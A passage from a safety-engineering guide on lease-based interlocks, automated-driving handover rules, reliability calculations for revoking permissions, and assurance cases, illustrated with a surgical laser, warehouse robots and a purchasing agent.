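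| 3 | (N − 1)W < Q < L | The initiator waits long enough for every participant to answer, but not longer than the outermost lease | 3 < 5 < 44 |
| 4 | (i − 1)W + Eᵢ + Rᵢ + Xᵢ ≤ L | Every lease ends within the outermost one, even if it starts late | 34.5 ≤ 44 |
| 5 | Eᵢ + Aᵢ < Eᵢ₊₁ | The inner device enters late enough to leave the required gap | 6 < 10 |
| 6 | Eᵢ + Rᵢ > W + Eᵢ₊₁ + Rᵢ₊₁ + Xᵢ₊₁ | The outer device starts to exit only after the inner one is safe | 38 > 34.5 |
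| 7 | Xᵢ > Bᵢ | The outer device's exit takes longer than the required gap | 6 > 1.5 |

Condition 4 applies to every device, and conditions 5 to 7 apply to each pair of neighbours.

The proof has three steps. First, every lease expires, so the system returns to its idle state within W + L seconds of each offer to the first participant. Second, each device enters its risky state at most once between one offer and the next. Third, the seven conditions ensure that the devices' risky periods nest with the required gaps, no matter which messages are lost.

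### The laser case in seconds

If nobody cancels and transmission takes almost no time, the worst case runs as follows, counted from the moment the ventilator accepts its lease.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 s | Ventilator pauses |
| 10–13 s | Laser starts firing |
| 31.5–34.5 s | Laser is safely off |
| 38 s | Ventilator starts to exit its pause |
| 44 s | Ventilator supplies oxygen again |

The pause therefore begins at least 7 seconds before the laser fires and continues for at least 9.5 seconds after it stops. The ventilator's lease lasts 3 + 35 + 6 = 44 seconds, and the pause takes up 41 of them. The theorem guarantees a slightly looser bound of W + L = 47 seconds on any device's risky period. Tan and colleagues set the limit at 60 seconds, assuming that holding one's breath for up to a minute is always safe.

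The sixth condition has the smallest margin relative to its size, 3.5 seconds. If the surgeon asked for bursts of 24 seconds instead of 20, the right-hand side would rise to 38.5 and the condition would fail. The proof would no longer apply, and the team would have to change the ventilator's lease or find another argument. The patient would not necessarily be in danger, because the ventilator would still take 6 seconds to resume. An error in the fifth condition is worse, because if both devices had the same entry time, the laser could fire as soon as the ventilator paused, with the oxygen still in the windpipe.

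Real devices do more than the pattern describes. A ventilator, for example, moves a piston up and down during normal operation. Tan and colleagues prove that engineers can add such behaviour inside one of the pattern's states without redoing the proof, if the added behaviour shares no variables, state names or messages with the pattern and meets other formal conditions. Manufacturers can therefore improve a ventilator's pumping without affecting the argument about the laser.

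An assurer should work from the later journal version, *A Lease based Hybrid Design Pattern for Proper-Temporal-Embedding of Wireless CPS Interlocking*, which corrects errors in the 2013 version. For instance, in the earlier specification a participant responds to an abort message labelled for the initiator, while the journal version gives each participant its own abort message. The journal version also states that every device must start in its idle state, and adds a guarantee that the system does not get stuck. After the supervisor begins a procedure, all devices will be idle together at some point within a fixed time. For the laser case, this limit is 83.5 seconds plus the laser's minimum idle time.

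#### The trials

Tan and colleagues tested the design in two 30-minute trials, with three computers in place of the laser, ventilator and supervisor. A volunteer wore a blood-oxygen sensor and breathed in time with a display. Random timers simulated a surgeon who asked to fire the laser after an average of 30 seconds and cancelled after an average of 18 seconds in one trial and 6 in the other. A Wi-Fi transmitter two metres away disrupted the radio link.

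| Average time to cancel | Leases | Laser emissions | Safety violations | Times a lease stopped the laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 s | Yes | 19 | 0 | 5 |
| 18 s | No | 11 | 4 | – |
| 6 s | Yes | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 s | No | 12 | 3 | – |

The journal version adds an experiment on a real cart that balances a rod while a remote camera has to record its riskier movements. There were no violations in 27 movements with leases, and 13 in 24 without them.

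The trials without leases show how easily a chain of messages breaks. If the surgeon forgets to cancel, the supervisor has to tell the laser to stop, receive its confirmation and then tell the ventilator to resume. If each message has a 5% chance of getting lost and nobody repeats it, the chain fails about 14% of the time. Even with no violations in 38 laser emissions, the true violation rate could be almost 8%, so the case for safety rests on the proof. The trials suggest that the program follows the design.

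#### The cost of waiting for a timer

A lease guarantees that the ventilator resumes, but not that it resumes promptly. The journal version compares leases with an older method by Kim and colleagues, in which the supervisor sends every device a plan at regular intervals (here 50 milliseconds) for what to do if the link then fails. Both methods keep the devices safe whichever messages get lost.

When up to 5% of messages were lost in the simulations, leases responded faster than the older method, constant polling, and used far less radio time. When half were lost, leases did much worse. In the worst run, the ventilator resumed 31 seconds later than it would have with a perfect link, compared with 0.7 seconds for polling. But polling took up to 92% of the radio capacity to coordinate 12 pairs of devices, while leases took 6%. A hospital with a poor link and one patient might reasonably choose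 polling.

#### What the proof assumes

The proof covers any pattern of lost messages, but it takes several other things for granted.

- Each device's timer is trustworthy. If the laser's clock ran 10% slow, its 31.5 seconds would last 35 and use up the whole margin in the sixth condition. Ordinary clocks are far more accurate than this, so the greater danger is a program that freezes and never checks its timer.
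- The device obeys its timer. A lease does not stop a laser whose switch has jammed on.
- Receivers detect and discard every corrupted message. The proof does not consider forged ones.
- The system is safe when every device is in its safe state. This holds for a patient on a working ventilator with the laser off.

The first two assumptions belong on the list of safety functions. The timer and the switch it controls need the same integrity as the warehouse robot's brake, and preferably hardware separate from the hardware that runs the main program.

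### Hand control back to a driver

Unlike the ventilator, a car on a motorway often has no safe state that it can reach alone, so many designs return control to a person. BSI (2023) describes a *transition demand* as a procedure for transferring the driving task to the human driver at the system's request. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, usually slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on.

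UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, requires the car to make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car may begin the manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, and should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car that holds 130 km/h for those 10 seconds covers 361 metres, then needs another 163 metres and 9 seconds to stop. The car must therefore issue the demand for a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, early enough to stop in time without the driver's help. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

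The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or touching the controls. This check detects a driver who has fallen asleep but not one absorbed in a film. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among those up for amendment in June 2026, so a project should work from the current text.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible during the handover. The person who must be ready to take over is the *user-in-charge*. While an authorised system is driving, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company is responsible for the system. After a transition demand, the immunity lasts until the person takes control or a set transition period ends. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023) defines the person in this role as someone who can intervene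 within a time that suits the other activities they are allowed. A system that lets the person watch films should therefore give more notice than one that allows only conversation.

#### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the two parallel texts as Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human, have an audited safety management system, and monitor performance after release.

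Neither text is automatically binding yet. Regulation 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. The global technical regulation takes effect only through national law. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country is expected to start adopting all or part of it, or to state in writing why it cannot.

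The rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user from those that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a security company's summary, says that features relying on a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, a safe and controlled state.

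One sign of readiness is where the user is looking. An amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs refers to "the driving task relevant area", which the proposed guidance divides into zones such as the windscreen, the mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, a glance at one zone may be enough. A camera can verify that the user glanced at a mirror, but not that they noticed a motorcycle in it.

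The guidance on testing is also fairly loose. One proposal on how to test the fallback response drops its references to the number of users and statistical methods, and encourages manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios. Another says that tests with users should not be limited to engineers. An assurer should still ask for the numbers, because a test with 20 people reveals little about the slowest 1% of users.

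### How long drivers take

Drivers usually put their hands on the wheel quickly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Takeover took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

Drivers differ in how long they take to resume control, even in the same situation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at about 113 km/h, with no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and drivers who were busy with another task were slower and more variable. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. A designer therefore cannot plan around the average time. The slowest times do not show how long drivers would take in an emergency, however, because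 many of these drivers were probably in no hurry when nothing was wrong.

Drivers also need time after taking the wheel before they can drive well. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation switched off. Understanding the traffic takes time too. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed people traffic videos lasting from 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the final scene. Their placement of the other cars stopped improving once the videos reached 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

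A driver who takes over after 3 seconds may therefore know roughly where the other cars are but not how fast they are approaching. A record of the handover would show a quick response, although the driver might not yet be able to change lanes safely. Both studies took place in laboratories, and drivers on a real road might pay more attention, or less after months without being asked to take over. The times still suggest that a claim about safe handover should rest on both how soon people touch the wheel and how well they drive afterwards.

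### Control, ability and responsibility

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, give a principle for judging such handovers. Control, ability, authority and responsibility should stay consistent as they move between a person and a machine. In particular, nobody should have more responsibility than their authority and ability allow them to fulfil. In a motorway handover under the British Act, these four can move at different times.

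| Moment | Who controls the car | Driver's ability to drive safely | Driver's legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car is driving itself | Car | Low if the driver is reading | Immune |
| Demand issued | Car | Rising | Immune |
| Driver takes the wheel after 3 seconds | Driver | Partial | Responsible |
| 40 seconds later | Driver | Largely restored | Responsible |
| No response by the end of the transition period | Car, which is stopping | Unknown | Immunity has ended |

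In the third row, the driver gains control and responsibility at once, but full ability may take another 35 to 40 seconds to return. A better design could reduce this mismatch by keeping emergency braking active, holding the lane and blocking sudden lane changes until the driver has had time to look around. In the last row, the driver has become responsible for a car that is still controlling itself. This doesn't make the car safer, though it may be fair to a driver who ignored the demand.

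Responsibility can also change while control appears to stay the same. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance, in which the system supports the driver without replacing them. Some cars may switch to driver assistance from automated driving and continue to steer, so the driver may not realise that they have to watch the road again. The UN drafting group has listed these transitions for future work, along with the rules for switching a system off.

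### Choose who takes over

Researchers disagree about whether a person is an adequate fallback. Because a distracted driver may not be able to take over in time, Schneider and colleagues think it cleaner to take the driver out of the loop completely. A person also gets less practice as automation improves, and then has to take over only in the situations that are hardest for the machine.

A machine that can drive may be unable to cope when something goes wrong. Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback* treats driving and performing the fallback as distinct functions, and notes that the ability to do one does not imply the ability to do the other. A human driver can follow a police officer's hand signals or choose a safe place to stop on a flooded road. Removing the driver also removes someone who might notice a fault the monitors miss.

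The UN rules' drafters have not fully settled the matter either. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes correcting text that suggested the two kinds of feature could meet different standards for stopping. Under the proposed text, both must aim to stop in a safe location and follow the traffic rules after leaving the conditions they were designed for. The group also dropped an explanation of how their fallbacks differ, because it had not fully explored the differences.

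An assurer's strongest position is to require an automatic fallback in every case and treat the driver as an addition to it. No rule can guarantee that a person responds, so the car must be able to stop without the driver's help. The driver's response then determines how often the car has to use the fallback. If a fleet issues 5,000 transition demands a day and 2% of drivers fail to respond in time, the cars will perform 100 minimum-risk manoeuvres a day, some of which may end in a live lane. A team could accept that only if it had shown that the resulting risk was low enough.

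The choice of who takes over also depends on how long the machine can stay safe by itself.

| Situation | Time available | Suitable holder of control |
|---|---|---|
| Worker enters the aisle | About 2 seconds | The robot's own brakes |
| Laser loses contact with the supervisor | Until the lease ends | Each device's timer, in nested order |
| Motorway ends in 3 kilometres | More than a minute | Driver, with an automatic stop as backup |
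| Main sensor fails at 130 km/h | A few seconds | Second sensor and automatic stop; driver if ready |
| Buying agent loses authority before ordering | Hours | Purchasing manager |

A remote operator could also take over, and the UN group lists remote assistance for future work. Remote assistance suits a driverless car that is standing still and needs directions. It is much less suitable at speed, because the operator depends on the same radio link whose failure may have caused the problem. Any remote authority should therefore be a lease that expires unless renewed, and the car has to be able to stop without the operator.

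When a software agent loses its authority, someone also has to take over its unfinished work. If the buying agent is stopped after ordering a brake but before arranging its delivery, the warehouse will be billed for a part it won't receive. The manager who becomes responsible for the purchase must be able to control it, so the system should list what the agent has done, what it has promised and which deadlines are approaching. The manager also needs enough time to understand the order and permission to cancel it.

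## Calculate how reliable granting and revocation must be

Two seconds was enough to stop the robot before it reached the worker, provided the light beams, controller, radio and brakes all worked. One of them will eventually fail, and an assurer needs to know how often the robot may keep a permission it should lose. Revocation is a safety function, so engineers can set a reliability target and calculate whether a design meets it. The same method applies to granting, because the controller must refuse any request to enter an occupied aisle.

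### Failure rates and demand modes

A component's *failure rate*, λ, is the average number of failures per hour of operation. At λ = 10^-6 per hour, it fails about once in 114 years of operation. If revocation requires several components to all work, their failure rates add up. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives an example, with invented but plausible figures, that combines a sensor at 10^-6, a logic unit at 10^-7 and a valve at 3 × 10^-6. The valve accounts for almost three-quarters of the total. The robot's brakes could likewise account for most of the revocation function's failure rate, so 10^-6 per hour is a demanding target for the whole function.

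A *dangerous undetected failure* is a fault that disables a safety function and stays hidden until someone tests the function or needs it. For example, a relay that has welded shut can't cut power to the robot's motor, but nobody notices while the robot is supposed to be driving. Technicians look for such faults once every *test interval*, T. Since a fault can occur at any time, it stays hidden for half the interval on average.

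The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that the function doesn't work when it is needed. Its average is about λT/2, the formula in HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*. With a failure rate λ of 10^-6 per hour and a test interval T of one year, the average is 0.0044. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* defines this average as the share of time the function is down, which here is 38 hours a year.

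IEC 61508 uses this measure only when needs, which it calls demands, are rare. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains the standard's three modes. A function is in *low demand mode* if needs arise no more than once a year, as with a home smoke alarm, and in *high demand mode* if they arise more often. In *continuous mode*, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. The target for each integrity level depends on the mode.

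| Level | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Frequent changes of authority can therefore lower the SIL that the same hardware achieves. If the controller revokes the aisle permission once in ten years, the PFD of 0.0044 meets the numerical target for SIL 2. If it revokes the permission 200 times a year, the function is in high demand mode, and 10^-6 failures per hour meets only the target for SIL 1. The granting function can move into high demand mode just as easily. If a robot repeats its request every second while it waits outside an occupied aisle, the controller must correctly refuse thousands of requests.

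*Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) calls the distinction drawn at once a year somewhat arbitrary. An earlier edition of IEC 61508 also limited low demand mode to two needs per test interval. *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?* (Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2011) notes that the 2010 edition dropped this condition. The draft third edition (IEC, 2025) keeps the three modes.

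### How often a revocation fails

One formula can cover both rare and frequent revocation. Let w be the *need rate*, the average number of times a year the controller must revoke the permission.

1. A fault can occur at any moment between two tests, so the time u until the next test is equally likely to have any value from 0 to T.
2. If needs arise at random, the chance of at least one during that time is 1 − e^(−wu).
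3. Averaging this over all values of u gives the chance that a need arises before the test finds the fault: 1 − (1 − e^(−wT))/(wT).
4. Faults occur at rate λ, so the rate of missed revocations is

λ[1 − (1 − e^(−wT))/(wT)]

The derivation assumes that faults are rare, that tests find all of them, and that the first missed revocation reveals the fault, which a technician then repairs. Each fault can therefore cause at most one missed revocation. With λ = 10^-6 per hour (0.00876 a year) and T = one year, the results are as follows.

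| Needs per year | Missed revocations per year | Need rate × average PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00042 | 0.00044 |
| 1 | 0.0032 | 0.0044 |
| 10 | 0.0079 | 0.044 |
| 200 | 0.0087 | 0.88 |

Multiplying the need rate by the average PFD works well for rare needs, but at 200 needs a year the result is a hundred times too high. The function fails 0.00876 times a year, so under these assumptions it cannot cause more misses than that. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* states the same upper limit. The multiplication would be right only if the robot could fail to act on a hundred revocations in a row without anyone noticing.

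This could happen with a software agent. If a buying agent keeps its access to invoices after revocation, nobody sees a machine fail to stop, and the fault may persist until the next yearly test. In that case 0.88 is the correct figure. To claim the lower figure, the operator has to confirm after every revocation that the agent has lost its access.

*Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Tveit, 2015) models a protective system that fails about once a year, is tested ten times a year and takes about 44 hours to repair. If the plant shuts down during repairs, the results agree with the formula to within a few per cent for need rates from 0.1 to 10,000 a year. If the plant keeps running, accidents at the highest need rate rise from about 1 to about 50 a year. The warehouse robot should therefore stay out of service from when the fault is found until it is repaired.

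#### Tests and real needs

Testing helps most when tests happen more often than revocation is needed. If revocation is needed 200 times a year, testing monthly instead of yearly reduces missed revocations by less than 6%. A self-test every eight hours reduces them from 0.0087 to 0.00075 a year, but it probably has to stop the robot to check the brakes.

Lundteigen and colleagues show that a PFD target can require an unrealistic amount of testing when needs are frequent. A gas flare needed twice a year requires about 4 tests a year, and one needed 20 times a year requires 36. With a tenfold stricter accident limit, the second flare would require 359 tests a year, which would wear out the equipment. They recommend counting successful responses to real needs as tests, alongside regular testing.

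However, responding to a real need tests only the parts used in the response. Jin and colleagues give the example of three gas detectors that raise an alarm when two of them agree. A successful alarm doesn't show whether the third detector works. Likewise, when a revocation order stops the robot, that doesn't show whether its lease timer would also have stopped it. The timer needs its own test, in which the controller stops renewing the lease and sends no order.

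Backup channels also complicate the calculation. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) simulated a two-channel system in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*. When tests were infrequent, the accident rate rose as the system was needed more often, then fell for a while because real use revealed faults in single channels. At these intermediate demand rates, the usual low-demand formula overstated the risk and the high-demand formula could understate it.

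#### When the need rate is wrong

The need rate is a prediction, and exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* shows that accidents can occur at almost ten times the tolerable rate if needs are more frequent than the designers assumed. In the table above, raising the need rate from one in ten years to one a year increases missed revocations almost eightfold.

A software update can change the need rate even if the hardware stays the same. For instance, replacing one long aisle permission with ten short ones may multiply revocations by ten. The operator should count revocations during operation and recalculate the required reliability if they occur more often than assumed.

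### Choose the length of a lease

A lease expires falsely when renewals go missing, and the number of these false expiries determines how far below the aisle's 0.94-second limit the lease can reasonably be set.

Suppose the controller renews the lease every 100 milliseconds, or 864,000 times a day, and the radio loses each message independently with probability 1%. If the lease expires after k lost renewals in a row, it will expire falsely about 864,000 × 0.01^k times a day.

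| Losses in a row that end the lease | Lease length | False expiries per robot per day | Extra distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 300 ms | 0.86 | – |
| 4 | Just over 400 ms | 0.0086 | 0.2 m |
| 5 | Just over 500 ms | 0.00009 | 0.4 m |

A fleet of 50 robots would make about 43 unnecessary stops a day with the shortest lease, and about one every eight months with the longest. The shortest lease would make each robot brake about 315 extra times a year, which is enough to put the brakes in high demand mode. With the longest lease, a robot that has missed its revocation order may drive for another 200 milliseconds, or 0.4 metres, but this lease is probably the better choice if the aisle has the space.

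#### Bursts of lost messages

These figures hold only if losses are independent, but a steel rack or another transmitter can block many messages in a row. If the radio still loses 1% of messages overall, but each loss has a 50% chance of being followed by another, a new burst begins at 0.5% of messages, or 4,320 times a day. A quarter of the bursts last at least three messages, and a sixteenth last at least five.

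The lease that ends after three losses now expires falsely 1,080 times a day, and the one that ends after five expires falsely 270 times. The extra 200 milliseconds reduces false expiries only by a factor of four, whereas it would reduce them by a factor of ten thousand if losses were independent. Even a lease of 0.9 seconds, close to the limit for the aisle, would expire falsely about 17 times a day, so the team would have to improve the radio link, for example by adding a second antenna that the same rack cannot block. Before choosing a lease, engineers should measure how long bursts of losses last on the site, including when trucks are moving and the racks are full.

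### Model wrongly retained authority

A *Markov model* can calculate how long the robot keeps authority it should have lost, which the number of missed revocations doesn't show. The model describes a system as a set of states and the rates of moving between them, where the next move depends only on the current state. ISO is drafting a report that derives failure formulas for machinery from such models.

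Three states are enough to model the aisle permission: granted, revoked and wrongly retained. Suppose the controller revokes the permission on average 6 times per hour of granted time and grants it 12 times per hour of revoked time. Let q = 0.0001 be the chance that a revocation order doesn't take effect, and let d be the rate at which the system ends wrongly retained authority.

| From | To | Rate per hour |
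|---|---|---|
| Granted | Revoked | 6 × (1 − q) |
| Granted | Wrongly retained | 6 × q |
| Wrongly retained | Revoked | d |
| Revoked | Granted | 12 |

In the long run, the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. Solving these balance equations shows that the permission is granted about two-thirds of the time and revoked about one-third. The share of time in the wrongly retained state is about

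(2/3) × 6q/d = 4q/d

If a supervisor discovers a failed revocation after half an hour on average, d is 2 per hour, and the robot wrongly keeps its permission for about 1.75 hours a year. If a lease ends the permission after half a second on average, d is 7,200 per hour, and the total falls to about 1.75 seconds a year. About 3.5 revocation orders a year fail in both cases, so the lease shortens each dangerous period but doesn't reduce how many occur.

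The Markov model gives the correct average exposure, but a claim about the longest possible exposure has to be based on the lease timer. In the model, a state that lasts half a second on average has a 14% chance of lasting more than a second, whereas a working lease with a fixed half-second limit would never last that long.

### Faults that depend on their order

An ordinary fault tree is static, as *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation* (2015) explains, so it ignores the order in which faults occur. But that order matters when a lease backs up a revocation command. If the radio fails first, the lease stops the robot, and a technician can repair the radio. If the lease timer fails first, nobody notices, and the robot keeps its permission when the radio later fails.

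A *dynamic fault tree* adds gates for such sequences, including one that is true only if the timer fails before the radio does. If the timer and radio fail at the same low rate, a static tree that counts both orders as dangerous roughly doubles the calculated risk.

*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) applied the method to guidance systems for cars. Its software combined fault trees for the functions and the hardware into a complete tree within milliseconds, then calculated the chance of failure over a 50,000-hour life. The researchers also varied how many hardware faults the safety mechanisms would catch. One scenario, calculated with a permitted error of 1%, needed 206,410 states and took no more than 12 seconds. That is fast enough for an engineer comparing designs, but too slow for the aisle controller, which has 0.05 seconds to decide.

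### Check probabilities during operation

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates whether a model with uncertain events meets a requirement, such as "the robot wrongly retains its permission less than one-millionth of the time". Sensor data can update the model's probabilities at runtime. *A Thematic Study of Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) describes systems that express such requirements in a formal logic and check them with a program called PRISM.

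*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) applies the technique to an underwater vehicle. The vehicle keeps updating the rates in a separate Markov model for each sensor. When conditions change unexpectedly, the software searches for a configuration that still meets the requirements.

The aisle controller could use a simpler version, in which it only compares the measured value of q with a threshold that engineers can calculate in advance. With the half-second lease, the share of time with wrongly retained authority is 4q/7,200, which stays below the one-millionth limit as long as q is below 0.0018.

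Measuring q quickly is harder. The robot loses its permission only about four times an hour, so if q rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, the first failed revocation would occur after about 25 hours on average. The renewal messages provide 36,000 measurements an hour, but they test only the radio, not the brakes. A runtime calculation can therefore respond in time to a worsening link, but probably not to a worsening brake.

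Larger systems also need much larger models. Twenty robots with three states each have 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combined states. *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023) partly addresses this by checking all configurations of an underwater robot in a single run. An analyst could treat each authority allocation as a configuration. But the study used a simplified robot with few features, so it doesn't show that the method can handle thousands of allocations.

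### What the failure rates omit

**Software and policy errors.** The calculations so far cover only random hardware failures, not systematic ones such as a revocation rule that ignores a second entrance to the aisle. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) warns that a claimed failure rate for software may be impossible to prove if nobody can derive the number with confidence. An assurer should therefore ask how the team verified the rule and its code, rather than accept a small allowance for software added to λ.

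**Common-cause failures.** Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, points out that the failure probabilities of several protections can be multiplied only if the protections are independent. In the Markov example, suppose 1% of failed revocations happen because the robot's processor has frozen, which also stops its lease timer. A supervisor then has to end the robot's authority, which takes half an hour on average. Wrongly retained authority rises from 1.75 to about 65 seconds a year, almost all of it from that 1%. A timer on separate hardware would help far more than a shorter lease. The third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions.

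**Learned components.** Suppose a camera with a learned model triggers revocation and misses one person in 1,000. If revocation is needed 200 times a year, the camera will cause an average of 0.2 missed revocations a year, about 23 times as many as the hardware. This figure applies only to conditions like those in which the camera was tested. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that the assumptions behind a learned component's training often fail in use, so the team should measure the miss rate separately for each condition in which the robot may hold the permission.

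### How much testing a claim needs

A team could try to avoid these problems by running the complete system and counting its failures, but showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10^-6 per hour takes about 3 million failure-free hours. That is 342 years for one robot, or almost three and a half years for a hundred robots running day and night. At a rate of 10^-6 per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in t hours is e^(−10^-6 t), which falls to 5% at about 3 million hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

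Those hours may not be valid evidence for another authority allocation. If a robot spends 90% of the test under the fleet controller and 10% under the dock controller, only 300,000 hours apply to the dock controller. From those hours alone, the team can claim no better than 10^-5 per hour for that allocation. If the test were spread evenly over the 1,024 allocations that ten permissions allow, each would get about 2,900 hours, enough to support a claim of only about 10^-3 per hour. Pooling the hours is reasonable for a brake relay that does the same work in every allocation, but not for software that follows a different path in each one.

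Hours can also be the wrong unit, because a robot that runs all night without a handover provides no evidence about handovers. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one revocation in 10,000 fails, a team needs about 30,000 revocations without a failure. At four revocations an hour, one robot would take about ten months, and the team would have to repeat the test for any allocation in which revocation follows a different route.

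## Build the assurance case and keep it valid in operation

Thirty thousand revocations without a failure would be strong evidence that the warehouse robot stops when ordered to. They would not show that the controller sends the order whenever a worker enters the aisle, or that it never assigns two robots to the same aisle. An assurance case combines the evidence for each of these claims into one argument.

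Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, traces the modern notations to a series of major accidents, including the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 workers. In the widely used *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), a *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* is the reasoning that connects smaller claims to the larger one they support, and a *solution* is a piece of evidence. Engineers place context and assumptions beside the claims they affect.

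### The argument for one aisle

Suppose two robots, A and B, share aisle 7, which has two entrances with a light beam at each. The controller gives the aisle to one robot at a time through a half-second lease that it keeps renewing, and revokes the permission when a person walks in. In goal-structured form, the argument starts like this:

- Top goal: no robot in aisle 7 hits a person or another robot.
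- Context: two robots, a dry floor and speeds up to 1.5 metres per second.
- Assumption: people enter only through the two entrances and walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second.
- Strategy: argue separately about the allocations, the changes between them and the equipment that enforces them.

Five goals, which the team derives from its hazard analysis, support the top one.

| Goal | Evidence | Doubt most likely to defeat it |
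|---|---|---|
| 1. Every allocation the controller can reach is acceptably safe or excluded | Hazard analysis of each combination; model checking of the controller | The analysis left out somebody who can command a robot, such as a technician with a hand-held panel |
| 2. The controller grants the aisle only when it is empty | Proof of the granting rule; trials with people walking in and out | A person was already inside when the controller restarted and began counting from zero |
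| 3. Passing the aisle from A to B leaves no overlap and no harmful gap | Proof of the order of steps; tests with late and lost messages | The controller frees the aisle when A's lease expires, although A is still standing in it |
| 4. Revocation stops the robot before it can reach a person | Worst-case timings, braking tests and reliability figures | The worker enters close to the robot |
| 5. The beams, timers and granting logic work when needed | Failure rates, self-tests and independent review of the code | One fault disables both the revocation order and the lease timer |

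Goal 1 has to allow for a person being in the aisle with a robot that holds it, because a worker can walk in while a robot is driving. Each of the two robots either holds the aisle or does not, and a person is either in it or not, which makes eight combinations. Four are harmless, because either no robot may drive or one robot may drive and nobody is there. The design excludes the two in which both robots hold the aisle. In the other two, a person is in the aisle and one robot holds it. The team has to claim that these two end before the robot can reach the worker, so Goal 1 depends on Goal 4.

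Goal 4 does not hold as it stands, because the two-second timing worked out earlier assumed that the worker enters 8 metres away. The robot and the worker together cover 5.1 metres before the robot stops, or 6.6 metres if the order is lost and the lease has to end the robot's authority. A worker who enters 4 metres away therefore defeats the claim. Limiting the robot to 0.5 metres per second near the entrances would reduce the distance to about 3 metres. The robot's own scanner would have to protect workers who enter closer than that, and the team would then need evidence for the scanner under Goal 5.

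Safety engineers call such doubts *defeaters*. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares the search for them with the search for hazards. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason the evidence is too weak for the claim, such as the team having tested an earlier version of the software. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence for the opposite claim, such as a video of a robot that kept driving after revocation. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

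Teams tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and Diemert notes that this bias may have contributed to the crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording the reasons for every doubt, especially when the team dismisses one, so a reviewer can check the reasoning.

For software agents, Goal 1 takes a different form because nobody can list the allocations. The warehouse could instead claim that all the agents in a purchase together never exceed the authority ceiling, and that even the worst use of all the authority under the ceiling would cause no more than acceptable harm. The most likely defeater is a route around the ceiling, such as a shared file that one agent can use to get another to act for it.

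### Link the claims to operating data

In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli introduced *dynamic safety cases* in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* as a way to manage safety actively throughout a system's life. They used an example from aviation. Researchers now also use the broader term *dynamic assurance case*, which Diemert defines as a model of the reasons for trusting a system. Under this definition, the model evolves with the system, and confidence in the model is reassessed after every change.

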